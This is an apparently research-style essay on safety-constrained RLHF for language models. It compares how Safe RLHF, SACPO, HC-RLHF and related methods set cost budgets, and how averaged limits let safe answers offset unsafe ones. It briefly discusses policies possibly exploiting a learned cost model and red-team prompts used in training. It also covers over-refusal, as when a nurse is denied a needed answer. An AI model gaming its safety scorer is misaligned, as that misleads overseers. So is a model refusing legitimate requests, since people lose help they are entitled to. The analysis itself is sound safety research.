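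The gap is narrower for Safe RLHF (10 and 4 points) than for SACPO (12 and 19 points), even though SACPO never trained against the cost model. It should be wider for Safe RLHF if the main problem were models learning to exploit the cost model. The cost model seems to undercount unsafe responses somewhat for trained models in general, which strengthens the finding that models with a very low mean cost still give unsafe answers.

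The last column of the table looks much worse, but it mostly reflects different prompts. About four fifths of the prompts behind it come from four outside datasets. For the Alpaca-based Safe RLHF model, the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe varied widely between them:

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Before Safe RLHF | After Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | 100 | 48.0% | 81.0% |
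| Malicious instructions | 100 | 15.5% | 66.3% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 19.8% | 42.7% |
| Everyday physical safety | 100 | 16.0% | 22.0% |

Training helped a lot with openly malicious instructions but hardly at all with everyday physical safety. One prompt of the latter kind asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. An answer counted as safe only if GPT-4o scored it above 5 out of 10, so borderline answers counted as unsafe. Even so, a single safety rate doesn't show the very large differences between kinds of prompts.

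These differences show how unevenly safety training carried over to unfamiliar requests. They are not offsetting in the strict sense, because the four outside datasets were not part of the training prompts and the averaged constraint put no limit on the answers to them. Peng and colleagues doubted the cost model's accuracy on such prompts and didn't use it to score these datasets, so no mean cost is available for them.

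Which method looks safer depends on the choice of prompts. On the PKU-SafeRLHF sample, GPT-4o rated 81% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, against 69% of SACPO's, but across all the prompts it rated SACPO safer. Wachi and colleagues also found SACPO safer than Safe RLHF, using GPT-4 as the judge on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. They measured how often the judge preferred a model's response to the starting model's, which can't show whether either response was safe.

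### The much lower harm rate in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues report a far lower harm rate for their own method, 2.45% after three rounds, or about one response in 41. Peng and colleagues found one response in 11 unsafe with the cost model and one in five with GPT-4o.

The number of rounds probably explains most of this difference. The comparison uses the Alpaca-based Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues released after their first round. Both groups started from similar levels of harm, 53% according to the human raters and 56% according to the cost model. A fall to 9% after one round and to 2.45% after three is quite plausible, even though the prompts and judges differ.

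The later rounds also changed the prompts. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful ones to the training set. Dai and colleagues also sorted the existing safety prompts by whether the model now handled them well, and adjusted the mix at the start of each round. They were in effect looking for prompts whose harm didn't show in the average and adding them to the distribution, which gave some weight in the constraint to kinds of requests that had none before.

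The constraint is still on the mean, and the added prompts can raise the mean only if they are numerous. Suppose again that safe answers score −12.5 and dangerous ones +20. Prompts that always get a dangerous answer would have to make up more than 29% of the training set before the mean exceeded a budget of −3, but Dai and colleagues describe the red-team prompts as a limited subset. The direct effect on the policy is probably more important. While λ stays well above zero, training penalizes every harmful answer to a new prompt, whether or not the mean is within budget.

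The stricter budget in the later rounds, −3 instead of 0, may have contributed little, because the model's mean cost on Peng and colleagues' test prompts was already −12.50 after the first round. The comparison is rough because each round had a new cost model, and the later ones were trained with a penalty on large scores, so scores from different rounds may not be on the same scale.

Dai and colleagues evaluated the model on prompts written for their 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. The red-teaming prompts resemble attacks the model had trained on. The 2.45% harm rate is therefore good evidence about the kinds of request the researchers had thought of or discovered, but much weaker evidence about others.

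Dai and colleagues count the fall in λ after the model meets the budget as an advantage because it avoids pushing harmlessness too far. They say that training in the third round mostly preserved a level of safety that was already sufficient. Peng and colleagues see the same fall as the source of the delusion. The harm from easing off depends largely on how many responses are still unsafe when λ starts to fall. It may be small if 2% are, but if a third of every batch is still unsafe, the mean is a bad signal for when to ease off.

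### Unsafe responses and dangerous prompts

Peng and colleagues generated one response per prompt in their evaluation, so the unsafe share of 9.42% doesn't show how many prompts are dangerous. The unsafe responses could come from a few prompts that the model always answers unsafely, or from all the prompts if it occasionally answers each one unsafely. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since Alpaca-7B's responses to identical prompts varied.

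Both groups published scatter plots of reward against cost, with a point for each prompt and its response. The plots show how widely costs vary, which the mean does not. But a point with a cost far above zero may come from a prompt that the model always answers unsafely, or from one unlucky sample. Distinguishing the two requires many responses to each prompt.

The counts also don't measure severity. A response with a cost of 0.1 and one with a cost of 20 each count as one unsafe response. The failure to warn about police prank videos lowers the safety rate as much as detailed instructions for a poison would. The published results therefore can't show whether the remaining unsafe responses were mostly mild.

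The unsafe responses weren't rare, either. Before safety training, more than half of the answers to the test prompts were unsafe, because the dataset mostly contains prompts about safety. In ordinary use, where dangerous requests are a small minority, safe answers would make up even more of the average and could offset more harm. This is a reasonable inference from the arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't test it. Peng and colleagues demonstrated offsetting among fairly common kinds of unsafe response, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same cost model for training and most of the scoring.

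As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with the three prompt sets. Per-prompt cost distributions for newer models trained under an averaged budget also seem to be unpublished. A sample like the one Huang and colleagues used to estimate λ, with many responses to each prompt, would provide these distributions and show which prompts a trained model's unsafe responses come from.

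## How have cost budgets for language models been chosen?

Most researchers have set the limit at 0, the cost model's dividing line between "safe" and "unsafe". The few who used other values have rarely explained their choice.

| Work | What the limit applies to | Values | Basis for the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | mean cost | 0 in the first round, −3 in the second and third | 0 is the safe/unsafe boundary; no reason given for −3 |
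| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | mean cost | 0 | none given |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | mean safety score | none in the main experiments | they vary β/λ instead |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | gain in mean safety score over the reference policy | eight values from −1.4 to 5.4 | reasons given for using a margin, none for these values |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | mean cost, in the constraint they criticise | 0 | chosen for convenience |
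| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025 | mean cost plus an allowance for sampling error | 0, then also −4, −7, −9 and −12 | 0 follows Safe RLHF; the others test stricter limits |
| Chittepu and colleagues, 2026 | mean cost of selected outputs | six values from −2 to −5 | a sweep around the model's own mean of −3.503 |

These numbers aren't on the same scale. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the first-round cost model that Dai and colleagues released, but Huang and colleagues reversed its sign so that higher scores indicate greater safety. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model for each round, and HC-RLHF, the method in the 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints, used a cost model trained for that paper. A limit of −4 in one paper may therefore be looser than a limit of −3 in another.

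As of October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a numerical limit on mean learned cost. The work in the table comes mostly from universities, with some authors at LY Corporation, SenseTime and Sony AI. Meta's Llama 2 may be the nearest case, but accounts of it differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* lists it among systems that use a safety model as a constraint, while Dai and colleagues say its approach requires adjusting the weights on reward and cost by hand.

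### Zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe

A cost of 0 for a single response means that the cost model puts the probability of an "unsafe" verdict at 50%. A mean cost of 0 has no such interpretation, since all of a policy's answers could be borderline, or half could score −10 and half +10. Zero is a natural limit for each response, but that doesn't justify using it for the average. Dai and colleagues carried the number over from their strict constraint without arguing for it separately.

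Peng and colleagues assume a limit of 0 without loss of generality. They are right for the averaged constraint, because subtracting b from every cost turns any limit b into a limit of 0. But they also define a response as safe when its cost is at most 0, so the subtraction can also change which responses count as safe. With b = −3, a response with an original cost of −1 would have a new cost of 2 and count as unsafe.

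HC-RLHF keeps the limit of 0 but drops the labels that make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes the label terms in Safe RLHF as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones, and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, so this training can't correct such a shift, and the position of zero depends largely on the network's initialization. The paper still counts responses scoring above zero as harmful and classes 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe.

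The HC-RLHF paper's GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because they don't depend on where zero is set on the cost scale. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF answer more harmless than the Safe RLHF answer in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with ties in the rest.

### Why −3?

Dai and colleagues don't explain why they lowered the limit to −3 after the first round, or how much safer they expected the change to make the model.

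Their results don't isolate the effect of the stricter limit, because none of their comparisons changes the limit alone. In the second round they also raised the step size for λ from 0.01 to 0.04, started λ at 0.5 instead of 1, and cut from 8 to 2 the weight of a term that ties the model to its original fine-tuning examples. The training prompts changed as well.

Dai and colleagues trained their third-round model, which had a harm rate of 2.45%, with a limit of −3. Later researchers seem to have overlooked this limit. Wachi and colleagues write the Safe RLHF constraint with a limit of 0, and so does the HC-RLHF paper. An experiment that uses 0 therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions that led to the 2.45% harm rate.

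The choice of limit can also determine which model a developer ends up with. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues trains a series of policies with different values of λ and returns the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. They report two such policies:

| λ | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

With a limit of 0, the algorithm chooses the first policy over the second. If these were the only candidates, it would select the second at a limit of either −3 or −9. The second policy's reward is 1.36 points lower, and its mean cost is almost nine points lower. The effect of a stricter limit therefore depends partly on how finely the developer varies λ.

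### Trying several limits

Several groups did not commit to a single cost limit. The HC-RLHF paper compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, checking each trained model on a large held-out dataset. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The experiment included only one run of each method per limit, and the paper acknowledges that this can't establish how often either method would fail.

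HC-RLHF's limit is stricter than its number suggests. During training it requires

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and K depends on the sample sizes and on the accepted risk of failure. The extra term allows for chance. Training checks the policy against the same prompts again and again, so a policy can look safer on them than it is. The authors multiply the two parts of K by 4 and 2 because these factors worked well in their experiments. With a 10% risk of failure, batches of 128 responses and a final test on 4,000, K would be about 0.5. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10, a limit of 0 would then hold the mean near −5. The extra five points protect against an unlucky sample, but not against errors in the cost model, because the guarantee concerns the mean of the learned scores.

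Chittepu and colleagues found only a narrow range of useful limits for their frozen model. A developer could learn where a limit starts to have an effect by first measuring the unconstrained model's mean cost.

Wachi and colleagues include a limit b in their theory, but their main experiments vary β/λ, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the weight on safety. They plot GPT-4's preferences on safety against its preferences on helpfulness, testing helpfulness separately with 129 harmless prompts. In a variant that needs less compute, they train one helpful model and one very cautious model, then average their weights in ratios of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1. They describe this as a way to approximate the optimal λ. But the optimal λ depends on b, so it is undefined without a value for b. The curve shows a range of compromises between helpfulness and safety, and the developer has to pick one.

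### A margin over the reference policy

Huang and colleagues require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a stated margin. In terms of cost, the condition is

mean cost of the reference policy − mean cost of the trained policy ≥ margin

Subtracting a margin from the reference policy's mean cost gives the equivalent absolute limit. Huang and colleagues prefer margins because a margin requires an explicit improvement and cancels prompt-specific shifts in the scores.

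Suppose that half the prompts are ordinary questions and half are dangerous requests, and that the reference policy's answers get average cost scores of −10 and +6 respectively. The mean is −2. An absolute limit of 0 requires no improvement, because the low scores on ordinary questions already offset the high scores on dangerous requests. A margin of 3 requires the mean to fall to −5, which training can achieve by lowering the average score on dangerous requests from +6 to 0.

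But it can also lower scores on the ordinary half from −10 to −16 and leave the dangerous answers unchanged. A margin therefore doesn't count low scores the reference policy already had, but further reductions on harmless prompts can still offset dangerous answers elsewhere.

The margins Huang and colleagues tested may be less strict than a limit of 0. Their reference policy was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and Peng and colleagues measured a mean cost of +6.24 for Alpaca-7B on their own test prompts. If that figure also held for Huang and colleagues' prompts, even the largest margin, 5.4, would leave the mean slightly above zero, and reaching a limit of −3 would take a margin of more than 9. The smallest margin, −1.4, allows the trained policy to be less safe than the reference.

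### Stopping where the score stops being useful

A limit can also mark the point where a score stops tracking what it is supposed to measure. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained language models on combinations of reward models. They found that increases in each score past a certain value coincided with worse results on a separate evaluation, so they constrained each score to stay within its useful range.

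Their scores measured the quality of text, but a developer could use the same approach to set a cost budget. The developer would lower the limit step by step, have an independent judge rate the safety of the answers each time, and stop when the judge no longer found them safer. This would at least base the budget on something outside the cost model. No published harm budget for a language model appears to have been set this way, and the test would still measure only average safety unless the judge's results were broken down by prompt.

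### What one unit of cost measures

If p is the predicted probability that annotators would call a response unsafe, the cost model of Dai and colleagues implies

C(x, y) = ln(p/(1 − p))

so one more unit of cost multiplies the odds of an "unsafe" verdict by about 2.7. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in cost is likewise the log-odds that annotators would rank the first as more harmful.

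Both quantities measure how predictable people's judgments are, not how much damage a response could do. If everyone can see that one insult is slightly ruder than another, the model is likely to give them very different costs. If experts would disagree about which of two answers about poisons is more dangerous, the model is likely to give them similar costs, even if the difference between the answers could decide whether someone dies.

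Training on average cost gives equal weight to equal changes in score. Lowering one response from +1 to −2 counts as much toward meeting the budget as lowering another from −10 to −13. The first change cuts the predicted probability of an "unsafe" verdict from 73% to 12%, while the second cuts it from about 50 in a million to 2 in a million.

There are only two labels, so they can't add information about severity. The 14 categories of harm include terrorism and child abuse, but also vulgar language and discussion of divisive political topics, so an answer that helps someone plan an attack gets the same label as one that swears.

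The rankings contain some information about severity, but only within a prompt. Annotators always compared two responses to the same prompt, so they never ranked an answer about explosives against an insult given in reply to a different question. The cost model may learn something about severity across prompts from its pretraining as a language model, or from how consistently people condemn certain topics. But nothing in its training data requires the worst kinds of harm to have the highest scores, and an average over prompts relies on scores being comparable between prompts.

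### How low should a harmless answer score?

The safety labels place responses above or below zero, but they hardly determine how far below zero a harmless answer should be. Suppose every response to a cooking question is safe and scores −5. Lowering all of these scores to −15 leaves the comparisons unchanged and reduces the label loss by less than 0.007 per response, but it adds ten points of slack to the budget for every such answer. So the labels only partly remove the prompt-specific shifts that Huang and colleagues warn about. They do least on harmless prompts, where low scores can offset harmful responses to other prompts.

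In the first round, Dai and colleagues did not limit how far these scores could fall. In the later rounds, they applied a penalty of 0.01 times the mean squared score. By a simple calculation, the loss for a safe response that takes part in no comparisons is then lowest at a cost of about −3.4, where σ(C) = 0.01 · |C|. For two safe responses that annotators always rank in the same order, the loss is lowest at costs of about −2.5 and −5.5, with a mean of −4.

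A real cost model won't match these values exactly, because it has to fit many responses with shared weights. But if safe answers in the later rounds scored around −4 and dangerous ones around +4, a budget of −3 would be fairly strict. The formula for the largest dangerous share gives (−3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 13%, compared with 29% when safe answers score −12.5 and dangerous ones +20. A budget of −3 may therefore have worked better for Dai and colleagues than it would for someone who applies it to their first-round cost model, which is the one later papers mostly use.

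The mix of prompts, which Dai and colleagues changed from round to round, also affects whether a policy meets its budget. Suppose a policy's mean cost is −10 on ordinary prompts and +1 on the others. If 30% of the prompts are ordinary, its overall mean is −2.3, which is above a budget of −3. If 40% are ordinary, the mean is −3.4, and the same policy meets the budget with the same answers. A published budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt mix is published with it.

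### How accurate are the cost models?

The three cost models predict rankings with 74% to 76% accuracy and safety labels with 85% to 96% accuracy. Rankings are hard to predict partly because people disagree about them. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed on safety in 66.53% of cases. If this figure refers to rankings, and each annotator sides with the majority with probability q on every pair, then two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = 79%. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's view would then match an individual annotator only 79% of the time. By this estimate, the cost models' ranking accuracy is already close to the maximum, and a larger network wouldn't improve it much without more consistent annotators.

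The fall in label accuracy from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second is more worrying. The first-round cost model scored answers from Alpaca-7B before any safety training. The later cost models scored answers from models that had already had some safety training, including answers to prompts written to defeat those models. Safety training probably removed many of the obviously harmful answers and left more borderline ones. The penalty on large scores might also have lowered the accuracy, although it shouldn't move many responses across zero. A unified cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on balanced data from all three rounds matched 86% of the labels but only 70% of the rankings.

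The first-round cost model's 96% accuracy applies to answers from a model without safety training. Liu et al. and Huang et al. reused the cost model to train and score new policies, whose answers may be harder to judge.

Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, which requires about five responses per prompt. Dai and colleagues collected three to six, so the example is realistic in that respect. But Pandit and colleagues count each label once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, each comparison includes a label term for each of its two responses, so there are twice as many label terms as comparisons, however many responses are collected. Five responses, for example, produce ten comparisons and twenty label terms.

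With this weighting, the comparisons can't push a safe answer's score above zero. In Pandit and colleagues' example, the safer of two harmless answers scores −0.9. The best score for the other is then −0.45, where the pull from the comparison equals the pull from its own label, and this is still on the correct side of zero.

The misjudgements they collected are still real, and probably have other causes, such as inconsistent labels or a network that reacts to alarming words in the prompt. The answer that suggests calling a locksmith scored 0.80, which corresponds to a 69% chance of an "unsafe" verdict. An error of this size barely changes a mean, because one answer at −20 offsets 25 such errors. It matters much more under a limit on individual responses, which the locksmith answer would violate.

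Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, which relies on labels alone and would give a cleaner scale. Training then improved harmlessness much less than it did with a cost model trained on both labels and comparisons. They think this is because the comparisons indicate how to improve a response, while the labels indicate when the model is safe enough for λ to fall. Neither use requires the cost score to be a measure of harm that can be added up.

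### What a mean of −3 allows

The same mean can come from very different distributions of cost:

| Costs of the responses, each with a mean of −3 | Share above zero | Average predicted chance of an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 16.7 | 43% | 43% |
| 62% at −12.5 and 38% at +12.5 | 38% | 38% |

All three policies meet a budget of −3. The cost model classes almost none of the first policy's answers as unsafe, but around two in five of the answers from each of the other two. If the plus-or-minus figure that Liu and colleagues report is a standard deviation, the 16.7 comes from the policy they preferred, so a spread this wide is realistic.

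Real costs don't follow a bell curve exactly, because the cost model tends to separate responses into a safe cluster and an unsafe one, but the approximation is roughly right for at least one trained model. Liu and colleagues measured a mean cost of −11.64, plus or minus 10.14, for the first-round Safe RLHF model. A bell curve with that mean and spread would put about 13% of responses above zero. Peng and colleagues counted 9.42% above zero on a different set of test prompts.

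Working backwards from a target to a budget is just as uncertain. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of responses to have a cost above zero. If costs follow a bell curve, the mean has to be 2.33 standard deviations below zero. The budget would then be about −2.3 with a standard deviation of 1, −24 with the standard deviation Liu and colleagues measured for the Safe RLHF model, and −39 with that of their own preferred policy. Training changes the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the developer can't know the right budget in advance.

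## What changes when the threshold applies to each prompt?

When the threshold applies to each prompt, safe answers to cooking questions can no longer offset dangerous answers about poisons. But the threshold still limits only the average harm across responses to a prompt, so dangerous answers to a question about poisons can be offset by safe answers to the same question.

### Three limits in order of strictness

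As before, c(x) is the average cost of the policy's responses to prompt x. The averaged constraint is

E[c(x)] ≤ b

The per-prompt threshold is

c(x) ≤ b for every prompt x in D

The per-response constraint is

C(x, y) ≤ b for every prompt x in D and every response y that π can give

If all three constraints use the same b, a policy that meets the per-response constraint also meets the per-prompt threshold, and one that meets the per-prompt threshold also meets the averaged constraint, because numbers that are all at most b can't average more than b. Neither implication holds in reverse.

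In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) prove for reinforcement learning in general that a policy that meets the threshold from every starting state also meets it on average. The threshold limits the expected total cost from each starting state, which for a language model is the prompt.

The order may not hold if the thresholds differ, for example when the per-prompt threshold is 0 and the averaged budget is −3. If costs can't be negative and b is 0, all three limits coincide.

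Papers on language models tend to skip the per-prompt threshold, which lies between the per-response constraint and the average over prompts. Peng and colleagues mention constraints "imposed on every prompt" in their abstract, but they define "critical safety" as a cost of at most 0 for every pair of prompt and response, which is the per-response constraint. Dai and colleagues and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* go directly from the per-response constraint to the average, because keeping the cost of every possible response below zero is so hard. That difficulty is a good reason to give up the per-response constraint, but it doesn't rule out a per-prompt threshold, which limits a mean that can be estimated from samples.

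### A separate price for each prompt

The training objective already splits into a separate part for each prompt. A per-prompt threshold splits the constraint too, so each prompt has its own problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(x) subject to c(x) ≤ b

Here E averages over the responses to x alone, and KL(x) is the divergence from the reference policy on that prompt. The solution has the same form as under an averaged budget, except that each prompt has its own multiplier:

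π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λ(x)C(x, y))/β)

The search for λ(x) starts at zero. If c(x) is already at most b, λ(x) stays at zero and cost does not affect the answer. Otherwise, λ(x) is raised until c(x) equals b. This works because raising λ(x) never increases c(x). *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for an agent choosing its next action with its history held fixed, which is similar to a language model answering a fixed prompt. As λ(x) rises, c(x) falls at a rate equal to the variance of the costs on that prompt divided by β. Raising λ(x) therefore has little effect on c(x) when the prompt's likely responses all have about the same cost.

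The table applies the same threshold, 0.568, to the earlier example with a common and a rare prompt:

| What the limit of 0.568 applies to | λ, common prompt | λ, rare prompt | Harmful answer, common prompt | Harmful answer, rare prompt | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over prompts | 1 | 1 | 27% | 88% | 0.568 | 0.319 |
| Each prompt | 0.96 | 1.95 | 28% | 14% | 0.568 | 0.290 |
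| Each response | no finite value | no finite value | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The per-prompt threshold makes answers to the rare prompt much safer, but average harm doesn't fall at all. The harm budget freed on the rare prompt is used on the common one, whose answers become very slightly more harmful. Someone who cares only about total harm gains nothing and loses some reward.

But protecting the rare prompt through the average sacrifices far more reward. To reduce its harmful answers to 14% with a single λ, the developer would have to cut the averaged budget from 0.568 to about 0.11. The average reward would then be 0.06 instead of 0.290, because the higher λ would also apply to the common prompt.

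The rare prompt's frequency has no effect on λ(x). If the prompt came up once in a million, its multiplier would still be 1.95 and the probability of the harmful answer would still be 14%. But a prompt that D doesn't contain has no threshold under either limit.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have studied such multipliers for longer, mostly for robots and vehicles. Ma and colleagues point out that the multipliers also show where the risk lies, because λ is zero at a state where the limit has no effect, positive where the limit binds, and grows without bound where no policy can meet it. In the example, the rare prompt's multiplier is twice the common one's, so a developer would know where to look. An averaged budget doesn't show which states are safe, and Ma and colleagues count this among its "fatal flaws".

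A developer can't store a multiplier for every possible prompt, so a second neural network has to predict λ(x) from x. Ma and colleagues train one alongside the policy, and *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit for autonomous driving, includes a version of their method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multipliers lag behind the policy and then overshoot, and that an overshoot at one state spreads to similar ones. The network may then penalise safe states close to hazards. Once the policy stops visiting a state, the network may also lose a penalty that is still needed there.

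Zhang and colleagues still prefer separate multipliers, because a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in hazardous ones. They propose a way to stabilize training, but not for language models. For a language model, a safe state close to a hazardous one might be a novelist's question about picking a lock, which looks a lot like a burglar's.

### Offsetting within one prompt

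Suppose a policy refuses a prompt 60% of the time, with a harm score of −12.5, and gives a dangerous answer the other 40% of the time, with a harm score of +18. Its average score on that prompt is 0.6 × (−12.5) + 0.4 × 18 = −0.3, so it meets a per-prompt threshold of 0. But a user who sends the prompt five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

The formula for the largest dangerous share, (b + m)/(M + m), now applies to the responses to a single prompt. With the earlier costs of −12.5 and +20, a threshold of 0 allows up to 38% of the responses to every prompt to be dangerous. This is better than an averaged budget, which can allow dangerous responses to some prompts every time. The per-prompt threshold helps a user who asks once and trusts the answer, but does little against someone who wants a recipe and is willing to try again.

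A limit on each prompt gives stronger protection if costs can't be negative. In the earlier example with a 1% budget for harm, it rules out the policy that always answers a few prompts harmfully. Someone trying to get a harmful answer then needs at least a hundred attempts on average, whichever prompt they choose.

A developer can also apply the limit partway through an answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this with SITAlign, which steers a frozen model as it writes. Before each token, SITAlign estimates the finished answer's harmlessness score and requires the expected score to stay above a threshold. Each prompt, and each point in the answer, has its own multiplier. Computing the multiplier exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates it.

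Early in the answer, this limit works like a per-prompt threshold. Towards the end, little of the answer is left to average over, so the limit comes close to a per-response constraint. By then, though, the text may already be too harmful for the rest of the answer to bring it within the limit.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response its own harm budget. Their method subtracts each token's harm score from the budget as the model writes, and imposes a very large penalty once the budget is gone. The scores can't be negative, because then a harmless sentence could refill the budget. In theory the method makes safe responses almost certain, but in practice it can search only a limited number of continuations. Ji and colleagues report that 91.04% of responses were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with a model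 that already had safety training.

### Prompts with no acceptable answer

A model can meet an averaged budget if the lowest harm possible on each prompt averages b or less across prompts. The stricter limits require every prompt to have at least one response whose harm is no more than b.

In control problems, there may be no response that meets the threshold. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car so close to an obstacle and moving so fast that it will crash whatever the driver does. They exclude such states from the constraint and use the safest available policy there.

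A limit that is easy to meet on average may be impossible to meet on every prompt. A language model can nearly always refuse, but refusing helps only if its cost is below the threshold. In the earlier cooking example, every cooking answer costs −5 and refusing the rare prompt costs 0. A policy can then easily meet an averaged budget of −3, but no policy can meet a threshold of −3 on the rare prompt.

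Errors in the cost model can also make a safe refusal fail the threshold. Pandit and colleagues found such a refusal in response to a user who wanted sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses, calls social engineering dangerous and unethical, and tells the user not to attempt it. Human judges labelled it safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model scored it as unsafe, at 0.70. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Under a per-prompt threshold of 0, a policy that always gave this refusal would fail, and training might teach the model to refuse without those words, with no improvement in safety.

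If refusals score clearly below the threshold, λ(x) is finite, and the upper limit that Wachi and colleagues derived for λ also applies to a single prompt. On the rare prompt, always refusing would lose 1.26 points of reward, counting the KL penalty, and bring the cost 0.568 below the threshold. λ(x) can therefore be at most 1.26/0.568, or about 2.2, and its actual value is 1.95.

The per-response constraint has no such safety margin, because it requires unsafe responses to have exactly zero probability, and the exponential formula never gives zero at any finite λ. Peng and colleagues give a related warning that the usual Lagrangian theory is likely to fail for strict constraints.

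### The price in helpfulness

At the same threshold, the per-prompt limit is stricter than the averaged limit, so the best reward under it can't be higher and is usually lower. In the example, the average reward falls by only 9%, because the prompt that changes most is rare. For the people who send that prompt, the reward falls from 5.28 to 0.85.

Some experiments seem to contradict this. Ma and colleagues report higher rewards than those of methods with averaged constraints. Peng and colleagues' rectified method raised the mean reward of Alpaca-7B by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. But these experiments compare training runs, which may not have reached the best policies under their limits. A method that trains better can gain more reward than it loses to the stricter limit.

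Much of the loss may fall on people with good reasons for asking. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and any useful answer counts as more harmful than a soup recipe. Under an averaged budget, low-harm answers like the recipe can offset the answer she needs. With the same threshold on every prompt, the model may refuse to answer her, which isn't necessarily safe if she has a patient waiting.

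One remedy is to let the threshold vary with the prompt, writing b(x) in place of b. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* notes that acceptable thresholds differ widely between users, contexts and tasks, but its main example gives a single number. GPT-4 judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and rated as harmless over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 on a scale where higher is safer. That percentage pools all the prompts, so −12 could be a sensible minimum for some kinds of request and far too low for others. The percentage also describes individual answers, while SITAlign sets a minimum for the expected score, which a mixture of very safe and very unsafe answers can meet.

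### False alarms

Errors in the cost model matter more when the limit applies to every prompt. Suppose good answers to ordinary questions have a true cost of −2, and the cost model's error varies by prompt, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. About 16% of ordinary questions then appear to break a threshold of 0. If the errors are independent, they would typically shift the average over 1,000 prompts by only about 0.06.

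On the affected questions, λ(x) rises until the measured harm falls to the threshold, so users get guarded answers to harmless questions. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the measurement error is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Measuring improvement over the reference policy, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids errors of this kind. If the threshold applied to each prompt, however, a positive margin would require safer answers to every cooking question, including those that were already harmless. A margin of zero makes more sense, since it would only forbid answers more dangerous than the reference policy's. But it would still allow dangerous answers to prompts that the reference policy already answered badly.

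Each estimate of c(x) also has sampling error. If the costs of the responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 100 responses to estimate c(x) to within roughly a point. With an averaged budget, the same 100 responses can come from 100 different prompts.

### The case for averaging

An averaged budget is equivalent to letting the optimiser choose a threshold b(x) for each prompt, provided the thresholds average b. In the example, reward is highest when the threshold is 0.54 for the common prompt and 3.52 for the rare one. The disagreement is about whether a higher reward justifies giving the rare prompt a threshold more than six times as high.

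Part of the case for averaging over prompts is practical. Chittepu and colleagues reduce the averaged problem to a search for one number, done once on a small calibration set. This is a strong argument against the per-response constraint but a weaker one against per-prompt thresholds, because each prompt's problem is just as simple. However, a developer has to solve that problem again for each new prompt, either by sampling many responses before answering or by trusting a network's prediction of the multiplier λ(x). Pandit and colleagues call tuning the multiplier for individual prompts "tedious".

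Averaging also allows harm only where it brings the largest gain, which is why its average reward in the table is higher. This is an advantage if the reward measures something worth having. But in Safe RLHF, a thorough answer about becoming a serial killer counts as more helpful than a refusal. The gain there is the satisfaction of the person asking, and few people would want to trade anyone's safety for it. The nurse's gain, by contrast, is a benefit most people would want to count. The reward model's scores don't reliably distinguish these two kinds of gain, and they reflect how predictably people prefer one answer to another, which may have little to do with how much good the answer does.

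The best argument for averaging applies when cost measures real harm that adds up across people. Suppose the cost of an answer is the expected number of people it poisons, and the budget allows an average of one poisoning per million answers. A billion answers would then poison at most 1,000 people on average, and applying the same threshold to each prompt would not guarantee a lower total. If the total is all that matters, it makes sense to accept the harm where avoiding it would mean giving up the most.

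Current cost models are far from measuring total harm. A cooking answer that scores −20 doesn't prevent a poisoning elsewhere, so negative costs don't belong in such a total, and positive scores don't measure the number of victims. Prompts would also have to occur as often in D as they do in real use. And one set of instructions for a weapon can be copied and used many times, so its cost would have to include all the harm people later did with it.

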